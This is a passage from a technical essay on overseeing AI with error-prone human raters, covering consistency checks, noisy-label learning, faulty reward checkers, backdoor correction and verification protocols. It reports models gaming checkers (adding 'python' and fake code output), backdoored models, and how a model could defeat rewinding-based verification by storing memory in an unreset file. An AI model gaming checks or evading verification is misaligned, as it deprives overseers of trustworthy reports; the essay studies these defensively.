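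A correlation across forecasters also doesn't limit the error rate of any one of them. Suppose 20 of 100 studies adjust for something they shouldn't, as the caffeine trial did. The raters judge everything else correctly but count every adjustment as a strength. They call all 20 studies sound, deny that any of them is flawed, and rank each one above an otherwise identical study without the adjustment. Their answers never contradict each other, but they are wrong about 20% of the studies because, like the program that multiplies by 67, they consistently compute a different function.

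Gu and Chen found something close to this in GPT-5.4. At high reasoning effort, the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some", and was wrong every time. If a question can't be settled, neither can its negation, so a model that gave this answer to everything would never contradict itself. Gu and Chen caught the errors because they had an answer key.

Comparing raters with each other also misses the errors they share. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses disagreements between judges to prove, with no false alarms, that at least one falls short of a required accuracy. For example, if two raters disagree on 27% of yes-or-no questions, their error rates must add up to at least 27%, so at least one of them is wrong at least 13.5% of the time. The raters with shared errors in the previous section disagree exactly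 that often, but each is wrong 20% of the time. The more errors raters share, the further this lower bound falls below the true error rate. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) acknowledges that the method can't detect when judges who agree are wrong.

A contradiction also doesn't show which answer to change. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its own probabilities to make them more consistent with each other. It became more consistent on the checks it used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate.

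*The best forecasters agree with themselves*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports more success. A repair step improved the accuracy of all nine AI agents tested, four of them by a statistically significant amount. But the step relied heavily on knowledge of the world as well as logic. In one example, an agent put the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance of it invading Austria at 7%. These numbers break no axiom, and they look absurd only to someone who knows that Austria is an unlikely target. The reviewing model supplied that kind of knowledge. If it had shared the agent's misconception, it would have had no reason to change either number.

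Methods that look for consistent labels can settle on the wrong concept. In an experiment in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), models labeled online comments as sexually explicit or not, with no answer key or with one only for easy cases. For all but one method, the labels matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better. Andrews (2026) points out more generally in *Revealed Rationality* that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice with terrible beliefs and goals.

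### Questions with known answers

The neighbour test needed only one known value to rule out the wrong linear functions. This doesn't work for judgments, because too many sets of answers are consistent. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions and their negations without contradiction, and learning one right answer only halves that number, so an overseer needs many known answers.

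An overseer can estimate the raters' error rate by mixing questions with known answers into their ordinary work and counting the mistakes. Suppose the overseer draws n such questions at random and the raters get them all right. If their error rate were δ or more, the probability of this would be at most (1 − δ)ⁿ. This bound falls to 5% when n is about 3/δ, so a run of about 3/δ correct answers shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below δ.

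The exact number of questions is 299 for δ = 1% and 29,956 for δ = 0.01%. At half an hour per question, the larger test would take about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one rater. Good raters may also fail the test. If their true error rate is 0.5%, they have only a 22% chance of answering 299 questions without a mistake. Allowing one mistake helps, but raises the number of questions from 299 to about 470.

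A self-corrector would greatly reduce the number of questions needed for certification. The two-query method works comfortably at an error rate of 12.5%, which takes only 23 questions to certify, and repeating the method then makes the corrected answers as reliable as needed. Without a corrector, an overseer who can accept only one wrong verdict in 10,000 has to certify that rate directly.

The answer key would have to be at least as reliable, and the audits of physics tests suggest that expert keys fall far short of that. If the raters make the same mistake as the key, the test counts their wrong answer as right.

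The calculation also assumes that the planted questions are a random sample of the questions that matter. Questions with known answers are probably easier than average, and raters who recognise them may take more care. The sample also goes out of date as the model changes what raters see. If training can make some questions up to 20 times as common, keeping the error rate below 5% requires showing that it is below 0.25% on the original distribution, which takes 1,197 questions. The overseer could instead sample from the trained model's work, but known answers are hardest to find there. Planting typical human mistakes is a doubtful substitute, since *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that AI agents will make errors that don't resemble human ones.

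### A slower, better panel

An overseer without an answer key can give a random sample of questions to a panel of better-qualified people with more time, then count how often the panel disagrees with the ordinary raters. If they disagree on 6% of questions and the panel is wrong on 2%, the raters' error rate is between 4% and 8%.

However, the 2% needs evidence behind it, because if it is a guess, the range is too. And if the panel and the raters misunderstand the same 5% of questions, those errors never show up as disagreements.

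Extra effort doesn't always bring people closer to the truth either, as the laypeople in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment showed. A panel of specialists might well do better, but UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, another part of its research agenda, lists as an open question whether more time, discussion or pooling of raters improves judgments of AI outputs. Researchers could test this on questions with known answers, but they would have to assume that any benefit carries over to questions without known answers.

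### Choosing a bound that nobody can verify

Irving's 2025 post on systematic human errors assumes that people are wrong on at most a certain share of questions, and proposes a debate protocol meant to withstand that many errors. In the comments, a reader asked how to choose this share and didn't see how any experiment could verify it, since many of the questions people would have to judge have no source of right answers.

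Irving gave two answers. The first was that more resources, such as larger teams with more expertise and time, sometimes produce more accurate judgments. If overseers also know which distribution of questions matters, which Irving concedes is hard, this gives "some purchase" on the error rate. The second was for overseers to raise the bound until the system stopped making progress on the work they wanted from it, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. Irving calls this option less than amazing, but expects that some safety parameters will have to be set this way.

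The first answer is reasonable for moderate error rates. If a strong panel reviewed 299 random questions and never disagreed with the raters, that would be good evidence that the raters' error rate is at most 1%, not counting errors that both groups share. The panel would have to review about 30,000 questions to support a bound of 0.01%, and its own errors would probably outnumber the errors it was looking for. The reader's objection therefore still holds for very low error rates, and for questions that even the best panel would get wrong.

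The second answer, tuning, finds the highest tolerance at which the protocol stays useful, but it doesn't measure how often the raters are wrong. Suppose the protocol stays useful up to a tolerance of 2%, so the overseers set it to 1.5%. The guarantee applies if the raters' error rate is 0.5% but not if it is 4%, and the system may look equally useful in both cases. In safety research, the people who judge whether the system is making progress may also have the same blind spots as the raters.

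Tuning is still a reasonable way to get as much protection as the overseers can manage, provided they are willing to give up when the evidence shows that the error rate exceeds the tolerance. If a panel finds clear mistakes in 3% of a large random sample, a tolerance of 1.5% is too low, however useful the system is. If the panel finds none, the bound is more plausible, but the overseers are still assuming that the panel doesn't share the raters' mistakes.

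## Models trained on partly wrong labels, and correcting them afterwards

Overseers usually collect many human judgments as labels, then use them to train either the AI system itself or a *reward model* that predicts people's judgments. Training can remove errors, because a model may learn the pattern behind most of the labels without reproducing the exceptions, but it can also preserve errors or add to them. The outcome depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

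### Random errors cancel out

Angluin and Laird's *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988) studies a learner that is given labelled examples and a finite list of rules, one of which is right. Each label is wrong with probability δ, independently of the example and the other labels. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

Suppose a rule misjudges a share d of examples. It disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round. The probability of this is

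d(1 − δ) + (1 − d)δ = δ + d(1 − 2δ).

The right rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share δ of the labels. If δ is below 1/2, every other rule disagrees more often. For example, if 20% of labels on contract clauses are wrong, the right rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule that misjudges 10% of clauses disagrees with 26% of them. With enough labels, the learner can detect this difference and get arbitrarily close to the right rule.

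A learner needs more labels when some of them are wrong. Suppose it has a million rules to choose from and wants a 99% chance of a final error rate below 10%. By Angluin and Laird's argument, about 185 labels are enough if all are correct, about 10,600 if 20% are wrong, and about 96,000 if 40% are wrong. At 50%, the labels are random and carry no information about the right rule. Finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can take too much computation, but *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that researchers can adapt many efficient learning algorithms to random noise at any rate below 1/2.

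### An adversary can force a tie

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, analyzes a learner whose examples are each replaced by an adversary with probability δ. The adversary knows the correct rule and everything the learner has done, and may choose both the example and its label. The learner can guarantee a final error rate below α only if δ is below α/(1 + α). For a final error rate below 10%, δ must be below about 9.1%.

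Their proof needs only two rules and four kinds of example. Suppose the learner can already judge plain clauses and knows that either single exceptions are sound and double exceptions are flawed, or the reverse. In fact, single exceptions are sound and make up 10% of sound clauses, while double exceptions are flawed and make up 10% of flawed clauses.

The learner receives 110 clauses labelled "sound". Of these, 100 are genuine, including 10 with a single exception, and the adversary has added 10 with a double exception. The learner also receives 110 clauses labelled "flawed", including 10 genuine double exceptions and 10 single exceptions from the adversary. If the reverse rule were true, the adversary could produce the same 220 examples, so the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess would misjudge 10% of clauses. More examples don't help, because the adversary can keep the proportions the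 same. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* likewise states that the limit holds for any sample size.

Only one label in 11 is wrong, but the adversary puts all the errors on clauses with exceptions, where the learner is undecided. Half the labels on those clauses are therefore wrong, and the learner has no majority to follow. If errors at the same rate were random, each kind of clause would have about ten right labels for every wrong one, and the learner could follow the majority.

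The damage is also limited. Kearns and Li show that, given enough examples, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them keeps the final error rate below α whenever δ, the share of examples an adversary controls, is below α/4. If an adversary controls 1% of the examples, the learner can therefore get its error rate down to about 4%. But that error rate is for cases drawn from the same distribution as the genuine examples, which may differ from what people later ask the model to judge.

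Persistent human errors cause a simpler problem. If raters misjudge 5% of clauses because they always overlook the same flaw, a rule that ignores the flaw fits every label, while the correct rule fits only 95% of them. The learner therefore adopts the raters' rule, and more labels make this outcome more certain.

### Flipped preferences

Developers often collect labels as comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and marks the better one. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on such comparisons without a separate reward model. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, reversed some of the labels in a standard dataset and used it to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. In one version, they reversed labels at random. In another, they chose which labels to reverse based on the length of the answers, so that shorter answers seemed better.

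Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO when the rate of length-dependent flips was 20% or more. Cho and colleagues' method was more robust. It gives less weight to a comparison if a small, unfavourable change to the model would undo much of what the model had learned about that comparison.

Random flips still do harm when the number of labels is fixed. Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of labels at random and trained a larger model, Mistral-7B, on them with a common method. Its win rate on a test of instruction following was 25.1%, compared with 32.1% when trained on the original labels.

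Some corrections use a single noise rate for all comparisons. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) assumes this rate is below 1/2 and attributes the noise to cognitive errors and social biases. But such biases probably affect some comparisons much more than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a separate probability of error for each comparison from its features. However, if nearly all raters prefer longer answers, their labels can't show whether this preference is a bias or what people really want.

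*RLTHF* (2025) used a model's disagreement with human labels to find likely errors. It reversed 25% of the labels in one standard dataset and 20% in another, and DPO then gave better results on both. The reversals probably corrected more errors than they introduced. They couldn't correct errors that the model shared with the raters, because the model agreed with those labels.

### Wrong marks and wrong answer keys

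In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model produces several answers to each problem and an automatic checker marks them. Training then makes the answers with above-average marks more likely. This setup is convenient for studying the effect of wrong marks, because researchers can corrupt the marks and still measure the trained model accurately.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the open model Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems. With a set probability, the noise rate, they reversed all the test results for a batch of answers to a problem, choosing at random again each time the problem came up. Without noise, the trained model scored 89.0% on other problems. Noise rates up to 20% lowered the score by less than one point and a rate of 30% lowered it by two points, but the score dropped substantially from 40% onward.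 These estimates are rough, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing all the marks in a batch reverses the direction in which training pushes the model. If this happens to a share p of batches, the average push is 1 − 2p times its usual strength, ignoring limits on the size of each update. Angluin and Laird's formula contains the same factor. At 30% noise, the average push is 40% as strong but still in the right direction.

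*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, but its wrong labels stay the same throughout training. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using its own wrong answers to maths problems as answer keys. Accuracy was 1.5% lower than with correct keys when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8% lower when all of them were. Earlier work had found smaller losses even with keys that were supposedly all wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers in its dataset were right. With half the keys wrong, none of five improved training algorithms made up the loss, including one that was given the true noise rate.

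They also tested human errors. In a sample of 600 questions that ask for a database query, they found and corrected 372 faulty items (62%). Five models trained on the original items were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed for noisy rewards again did not help consistently.

A wrong answer key misleads a model only if the model sometimes gives that wrong answer. Otherwise, all its answers get the same mark and it learns nothing from the problem. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the misleading keys active and the useless ones inactive in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* A small Qwen model averaged 36.1% on six maths tests when half of its 800 training problems had inactive keys, and 44.5% when a tenth did.

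Yang and colleagues then replaced a problem's answer key with the model's own most common answer once that answer had stayed the same and become steadily more frequent. This raised the average from 36.1% to 44.9%. It works because practice on problems with correct keys also improves the model's answers to problems with wrong keys. The supporting theorem assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one in the key. That assumption fails when the model shares a misconception with the people who wrote the keys.

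### Checkers whose errors follow a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random checker errors with systematic ones. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. The results with faulty checkers were as follows.

| The checker's fault | Effect on training |
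|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in English | Much slower, but accuracy still rises |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

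When a checker wrongly rejects answers, the model can learn to avoid whatever causes the rejection, as when the Qwen model began to answer in Chinese. Wrong acceptances are more dangerous because they reward the model for producing more wrong answers of the same kind. When the checker accepted approximate answers, nearly every answer passed by about step 50, and the marks no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing "python", the model added the word and also wrote imitation code with made-up output, so training rewarded a habit that led to wrong sums.

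The error rate at the start of training didn't predict these results. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers only if they were slightly too high, or only if they were slightly too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but training went worse than when the checker accepted both kinds, probably because the errors pushed the model in one direction.

Using an accurate checker at every tenth step mostly repaired the runs in which accuracy had levelled off, but preventing the collapse required an accurate checker at every second step. An overseer who can get only a few expert labels might therefore cope with some patterns of error but not others.

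These faults were artificial, but checkers based on language models also make patterned errors. When Plesner and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter language model predict the test results instead of running the tests, the model they trained scored 87.1% at best, compared with 90.0% with accurate marks. With a 4-billion-parameter checker, the best score was only 70.4%. Each figure for a model-based checker comes from a single run, and the two checkers differ in both the number and kinds of errors they make.

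### Correcting a finished model from outside

After training, an overseer may have a model that is right on most inputs but wrong on some unknown ones. Such a model suits self-correction better than a human rater does because it can easily answer thousands of questions, and if each question starts a new session, its answers can't depend on earlier questions.

Goldwasser and colleagues use self-correction against *backdoors*, faults that a developer deliberately hides in a model. In their example, a tax office buys a model that screens returns for fraud with 90% accuracy. The seller built it to approve any return whose address contains a secret spelling variation, and sells the secret to tax evaders. Earlier work had shown that no practical test can detect some backdoors, so the method removes their effects without looking for them.

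The simplest version applies when the model predicts a number from n measurements and the right answers are close to a linear function of them, possibly with a constant added. The inputs must be uniformly distributed over a bounded, convex region (one without holes or dents). The method corrects the prediction at a point x* as follows.

1. Draw a point x uniformly from the region, and draw a straight line from x* through x to the edge.
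2. Choose a second point x′ on this line, a random fraction t of the way from x* to the edge, so that the probability of t being at most s is sⁿ.
3. Ask the model for its predictions at x and x′, and extend the straight line through the two predictions back to x*.
4. Repeat these steps many times and take the median result.

The usual method of querying u and x* − u would fail because x* − u might lie outside the region, where nobody has measured the model's accuracy. The rule in step 2 makes x′ uniform over the whole region, just like x. With ten measurements, the points less than halfway from x* to the edge make up 1/1,024 of the region, so x′ should land among them about 0.1% of the time. Choosing t uniformly between 0 and 1 would put x′ among those points half the time, which would help an attacker who had corrupted the area around x*.

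For example, suppose the two points are 80% and 95% of the way from x* to the edge, and the model predicts 132 and 138. The prediction rises by 6 over 15% of the line, which is a rate of 40 over the whole line. Since 80% of 40 is 32, the prediction at x* should be 132 − 32 = 100. But if the two predictions were each off by 1 in opposite directions, the result would be off by nearly 12. In general, the method magnifies small inaccuracies by a factor proportional to n.

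In return, the method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n. Learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of n labelled examples. An attacker can still control where the result falls within the margin of error. If the noise in the right answers is harmless, a refined version uses some correctly labelled examples to estimate the attacker's bias and subtract it.

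For polynomials of degree d, the method chooses d + 1 points on the line, each uniformly distributed over the region, and fits a polynomial to the model's predictions at those points. The method works if the model is badly wrong on less than 1/(20d) of inputs, which is 2.5% for quadratics. Small inaccuracies on the other inputs are amplified much more than in the linear case, by a factor of roughly (nd²)ᵈ, where n is the number of measurements. For a quadratic with ten measurements, this factor is about 1,600, ignoring constants.

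### Rebuilding a model from its main components

Another version of the method produces a complete new model. The model's inputs are lists of n yes-or-no facts, with every list equally likely. A *parity* indicates whether an even or odd number of the facts in a chosen set are true. If we write yes and no as −1 and +1, every function of the facts is a weighted sum of parities. A function is *Fourier-heavy* if every weight is either zero or at least some threshold τ in size. Shallow decision trees are Fourier-heavy, and so are rules that depend on only a few facts.

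The caffeine trial adjusted for sleep, which caffeine affects. Suppose a study is flawed exactly when it adjusts for a variable and the treatment affects that variable. This rule depends on two facts and is a sum of four parities, each with a weight of size 1/2. A list of 30 facts has about a billion possible parities. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can query the suspect model to find the parities with large weights. There are at most 16 of these when τ is 1/2. The method then discards the model and re-estimates each weight from random examples with correct labels.

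An attacker can't hide a parity or add a false one, because every weight in a sufficiently accurate model is within τ/3 of its correct value. In the example, a weight of size 1/2 stays at 1/3 or more, and a weight of zero stays at 1/6 or less. The algorithm therefore finds the same four parities whatever the attacker did, and the new weights don't depend on the suspect model. The model is useful only for identifying the parities that matter, which can be very hard to do from random examples.

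For yes-or-no verdicts, the theorem requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)², which is about 0.17% in the example. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 1,700 random questions, all answered correctly.

### Why the assumptions concern the true labels

All these methods require the model to be accurate on average, which a buyer can check with random labelled examples. They assume nothing else about the model, so it doesn't matter how cleverly an attacker designed it. The important assumption is that the true labels are close to a linear, polynomial or Fourier-heavy function. An attacker who controls the model can't change the true labels, but the buyer usually has to rely on background knowledge to justify this assumption.

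Correction is impossible if the true labels have no structure. If a separate coin toss had decided each input's true label, the labels of other inputs would provide no information about the label of x*. The only evidence would be the model's answer at x*, which the attacker may have corrupted.

No correction method can be useful for every distribution of inputs either. Suppose the model is perfect, so that querying it gives the true labels. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that such queries are hardly better than random examples for a learner that must cope with any distribution, because the learner can draw a large random sample, treat it as the whole population, and answer its own queries from it. A correction method that worked for every distribution would therefore save little or no labelled data compared with training a new model. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this result by assuming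 a known distribution, such as the uniform one.

In their setup, an attacker may choose both the model and the input x*, but not the distribution of inputs or the true labels. So the setup doesn't cover a model that influences the distribution, for example by writing the contracts that a reward model then judges. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary contracts would still be known, but the guarantee would apply only to the true verdicts on the distribution where that accuracy was measured.

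Randomized smoothing, which averages a model's answers on slightly altered copies of an input, fails if an attacker corrupts the whole neighbourhood of x*, and the attacker can do this while barely raising the model's error rate. When each input has 20 measurements, the points less than halfway from x* to the edge of the region make up about one millionth of it, so corrupting all of them raises the error rate by only about one in a million. In Goldwasser and colleagues' linear method, each query has the same one-in-a-million chance of landing in the corrupted area.

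### What human-labelled tasks would need

A reward model could be corrected this way only if overseers could describe each item by features that vary in a known way, and if the model were accurate on random combinations of those features. Many random checklists describe strange studies, so a reward model trained on checklists from real studies may be unreliable on them. Raters might also be unable to give the correct verdicts needed to measure the model's accuracy on these checklists.

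The correct verdicts would also have to follow a simple rule of a known kind. Additive scores and verdicts that depend on two or three facts might qualify. A verdict on a whole contract probably wouldn't, unless someone had first reduced the contract to a short list of relevant facts.

Even then, overseers need a source of true labels. A tax office can eventually find out whether a return was fraudulent, but for many tasks the only labels come from human raters. Suppose raters give two extra points to every study that adjusts for additional variables, even when the adjustment is wrong. Their scores are still additive, so a reward model can learn them exactly. If overseers use these scores as true labels, the correction removes the reward model's errors in predicting the scores but keeps the two extra points.

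Overseers could instead treat the raters' scores as the faulty program and try to recover the correct additive scores. But if the raters give undeserved extra points to half of random checklists, no linear corrector can tolerate that many wrong scores. If they give the extra points only when three particular features occur together, one in eight random checklists gets a wrong score, and a corrector for additive scores could recover the right ones.

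## Computations whose result survives some wrong answers

An overseer who can't correct raters' wrong answers may still be able to choose a task whose result would be the same without those errors. Suppose M, the full check that nobody has the resources to run, consists of judging whether each of 1,000 studies found that caffeine improves memory, then reporting whether most of them did. If the right answer is "yes" for 700 studies, raters can get any 199 answers wrong without changing the report.

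Chen and colleagues call a computation *ε-robust* if changing at most a share ε of the oracle's answers never changes its result. In this example, ε is 19.9%. The share ε describes the task, while the error rate δ describes the judge. The definition covers every set of 199 answers, so it also covers errors that an adversary has placed.

### Which tasks are robust

The tolerance depends on how M combines the answers, and usually on the answers themselves. For 1,000 yes-or-no questions, it varies as follows.

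| What M reports | Right answers | Wrong answers it always survives |
|---|---|---|
| Whether most answers are yes | 700 yes | 199 |
| Whether most answers are yes | 501 yes | 0 |
| Whether all answers are yes | 960 yes | 39 |
| Whether all answers are yes | 1,000 yes | 0 |
| Whether the number of yeses is odd | Any | 0 |

The last row is an *exclusive or* (XOR), the most fragile computation, because any single wrong answer reverses its result. An average is much less fragile. If the answers are scores between 0 and 1, changing a share ε of them moves the average by at most ε. A verdict that compares the average with a pass mark therefore stays the same if the true average is more than ε from that mark.

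The contract check from the first section tests whether every clause is good. If exactly one clause is bad, one wrong answer lets the contract pass. Overseers could make the check more tolerant by accepting contracts in which up to 5% of clauses are bad, but then a contract could pass with a single clause that ruins the client. They can't make a task robust just by lowering the standard, because that changes the task.

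Theorists have subtler measures of fragility, such as fractional block sensitivity, but random checks can directly limit the share of wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues' definition requires M to be robust on every input. Even a majority vote may fail this requirement, because some inputs produce a near tie. Guan and colleagues require robustness only on the input that the verifier is checking. The overseer still has to know that this input isn't a near tie, which is difficult when the answers are unknown. For a simple count, the prover can include the margin in its claim, for example by claiming that 70% of the answers are yes.

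Errors are harder to count when M is *adaptive*, meaning that it chooses later questions based on earlier answers. Suppose M first asks which of two research fields is relevant, then asks about 999 studies from that field. If the first answer is wrong, M asks 999 different questions. Chen and colleagues count this as one error, provided the oracle's answers to the new questions are right. They go through M level by level, and at each level they work out which questions M would ask given the answers so far, take the oracle's answers, and change some of them. Across all levels, they may change at most a share ε of the answers. An adaptive M must therefore reach the same result even when a wrong answer leads it to different questions, so in this example both fields would have to lead to the same verdict.

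### Why a single prover needs a robust task

For ordinary programs, a verifier can check a very long computation with little work. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that this is impossible for some computations that consult an oracle. For any number of steps t, there is a t-step computation whose verifier must make a number of queries roughly proportional to t. This holds even if the verifier can have a long conversation with the prover or the prover's computing power is limited.

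To see why, suppose M computes an XOR by asking the oracle 10,000 questions and reporting whether the number of yeses is odd. The true number is even, but a dishonest prover claims that it is odd. The prover picks one question at random and behaves exactly as an honest prover would if the oracle gave the opposite answer to that question. The claim would then be true, and the verifier should accept it.

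If the verifier makes 100 queries, there is only a 1% chance that they include the question on which the two worlds differ. Otherwise, it receives the same information in both worlds, so it must accept the false claim almost as often as it would accept a true one.

In debate, a second model could point to a misreported answer, but with a single prover the verifier has to find it alone. If the computation is robust, a prover defending a false result must misreport more than a share ε of the answers, so the verifier will soon find one by checking answers at random.

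Barbara and colleagues' theorem concerns an oracle whose answers are random. Human judgments have patterns, but a proof system that treats the human as a black box can't use those patterns.

### Committing first and checking afterwards

The simplest of Chen and colleagues' protocols for robust tasks has four steps.

1. The prover runs M, predicting the rater's answer to every question, and lists all the questions and answers.
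2. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list.
3. It proves that M, given the answers on the list, asks exactly the listed questions and reaches the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, a rater answers the same questions, and the verifier rejects if any answer differs from the list.

The fingerprint comes from a *hash tree*. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same code. The prover hashes every entry, then hashes the codes in pairs until one code remains at the top, which is the fingerprint. To reveal an entry later, the prover sends it with the neighbouring codes on the way to the top, about 20 codes for a list of a million entries. Changing an entry later would change the fingerprint.

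As in self-correction, the errors must be in place before the random draw. The fingerprint ensures this by locking the whole list before the verifier chooses which entries to check.

Step 3 uses a well-known protocol by Joe Kilian. The protocol works despite the oracle because M can read every answer from the list and so becomes an ordinary program. The overseers need an explicit description of M, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify tasks that people can't describe as a procedure.

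Suppose the tolerance is 5% and the verifier makes 40 checks. A prover that has misreported more than 5% of the answers passes with a probability of at most 13%, since 0.95⁴⁰ is about 0.13. With 90 checks, the probability falls below 1%. These numbers are the same whether M asks 10,000 questions or 10 million.

The guarantee is only *computational*, so it doesn't cover a prover powerful enough to find two lists with the same fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also give protocols with *statistical* guarantees, which hold against provers with unlimited computing power. These use a proof in which the verifier reads only a few entries and learns that the list is close to one on which M gives the claimed result. That is enough if M is robust, because small differences between the lists then don't affect the result.

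Adaptive questions complicate the statistical version. Suppose M asks two levels of questions, and the second level depends on the answers to the first. The proof for the second level shows only that its questions follow from some list close to the first-level answers. There may be many such lists, and the prover could choose among them after seeing what the verifier asks to read. Chen and colleagues therefore make the prover send a checksum for each level at the start, long enough that at most one nearby list fits it. The number of rater answers grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels, d. The verifier's own computation also grows with the number of questions M asks, unlike in the version with hashing.

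### Oracles that are exactly polynomial

The argument against single-prover proofs relied on two oracles that differ in one answer. That argument fails if the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, because two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere. Chen and colleagues use this fact in a protocol that needs only one oracle query and doesn't require robustness.

The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F, over a large finite field. G(i) is M's i-th question, and F(i) is the answer to that question. After proving that M reaches the claimed result with these questions and answers, the prover must reveal G(u) and F(u) at a random point u. The verifier then asks the oracle the question G(u) and compares the answer with F(u).

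If F contains even one wrong answer, it differs from the polynomial of true answers at nearly every point, so the single check almost certainly detects the error. For example, if both polynomials have degree at most a billion and the field has 2¹²⁸ elements, a wrong F passes with probability below 10⁻²⁹.

This works for a database because any table of yes-or-no entries can be extended to a low-degree polynomial. It doesn't work for a judge who makes errors, because answers that match a low-degree polynomial on only 95% of questions don't form one themselves. An honest prover may therefore be unable to find an F that matches all the answers. If the prover uses the correct polynomial instead, the verifier's one question may be one the judge answers wrongly, and the verifier would then reject a true claim.

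The verifier could in principle use a self-corrector to get the right answer to that question, but then a rater would again have to judge impossible cases, such as a study in which blinding has the value 37.

### Rewinding the model

Guan and colleagues noticed that overseers can save an AI model's state, ask it a question, and restore the saved state before asking the next one, which cryptographers usually can't do with a prover. The model then has no memory of the earlier question, so its answer to each question can't depend on the others, and in effect it has to answer from a fixed list.

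An encoded record replaces the fingerprint. The model works through M and computes this record of the oracle's answers and every intermediate step, but doesn't send it. The encoding is an error-correcting code, so a change in the record alters many symbols. The verifier asks for a few symbols, rewinding the model each time, to check that the record is consistent and leads to the claimed result. It then recovers a random sample of questions and answers from the record and asks the oracle those questions.

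One run needs about 1.8/ε oracle queries, or 36 when the tolerance ε is 5%, and accepts a false result with a probability of at most 1/3. The overseer can make that probability as small as they like by repeating the run with fresh random choices. For a fixed risk of accepting a false result, the protocols compare as follows, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

| Protocol | Provers it covers | Oracle queries | Verifier's own computing |
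|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint and random checks | Those that can't break the hash function | 1/ε | Hardly depends on M's length |
| Statistical, questions fixed in advance | All | 1/ε | Grows with M's length |
| Statistical, d levels of questions | All | d/ε | Grows with M's length and with d |
| Exactly polynomial oracle | Those that can't break the cryptography | 1 | Hardly depends on M's length |
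| Rewinding | All that the verifier can fully rewind | 1/ε | Hardly depends on M's length, after one-time preparation |

Rewinding must restore everything the model could use as memory, including its source of random numbers. If the model can write to a file that the overseer doesn't reset, it can store information about earlier questions there, and the guarantee fails.

Guan and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method uses no cryptography, because cryptography relies on unproven assumptions that AI is increasingly scrutinizing.

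They tested the method with the kind of judge used in the original debate experiment, a classifier that sees six pixels of a handwritten digit. For a given image and digit, M shows the classifier random sets of six pixels and reports whether more than half of its guesses are that digit. They varied the number of sets from 256 to 2²⁶, or about 67 million. The median tolerance stayed between 30% and 32%, so the number of queries the verifier needed hardly changed. It made a median of about 76 queries, and 80 with the largest number of sets, with a risk of about one in a trillion of accepting a false result. At a tolerance of 1%, keeping the risk that low would take 2,828 queries.

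The verifier took less total computing time than running M directly only when M made more than about seven million queries. But the classifier's answers came from a precomputed table, which made running M artificially fast. With human raters, the number of queries would matter far more. The prover took about 60 times as long as running M. In a separate test on a program without an oracle, rewinding made the prover about twice as fast as the prover in a cryptographic version of the same proof.

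The experiment gives little evidence about which real tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues used the first 50 images on which the classifier's majority was right and the tolerance was at least 1/8. The provers were all honest, so the protection against dishonest ones rests on the theorem. As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, a verifier that only needs to find a majority could ask roughly 76 random questions itself, without the prover. Their protocol becomes useful when M does something more complicated with the answers than take a majority.

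### When the human is wrong as well

All these proofs treat the oracle's answers as the truth and guard only against a prover that misreports them. In the digit experiment, if the classifier mistook a 5 for an 8, the protocol counted "8" as the correct answer, and a prover that recorded a vote for 5 would have failed the check.

Neither paper states a bound for the case in which the human is also wrong. I inferred the bound below from their definitions, and it is not a published theorem. Suppose M asks a fixed set of questions and its result stays the same when any share ε of the right answers is changed. The argument compares three lists of answers.

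- The rater's list differs from the right answers in at most a share α of places.
- The prover's list differs from the rater's in at most a share β of places, because random checks would very probably have exposed more misreports than that.
- The prover's list therefore differs from the right answers in at most a share α + β of places.

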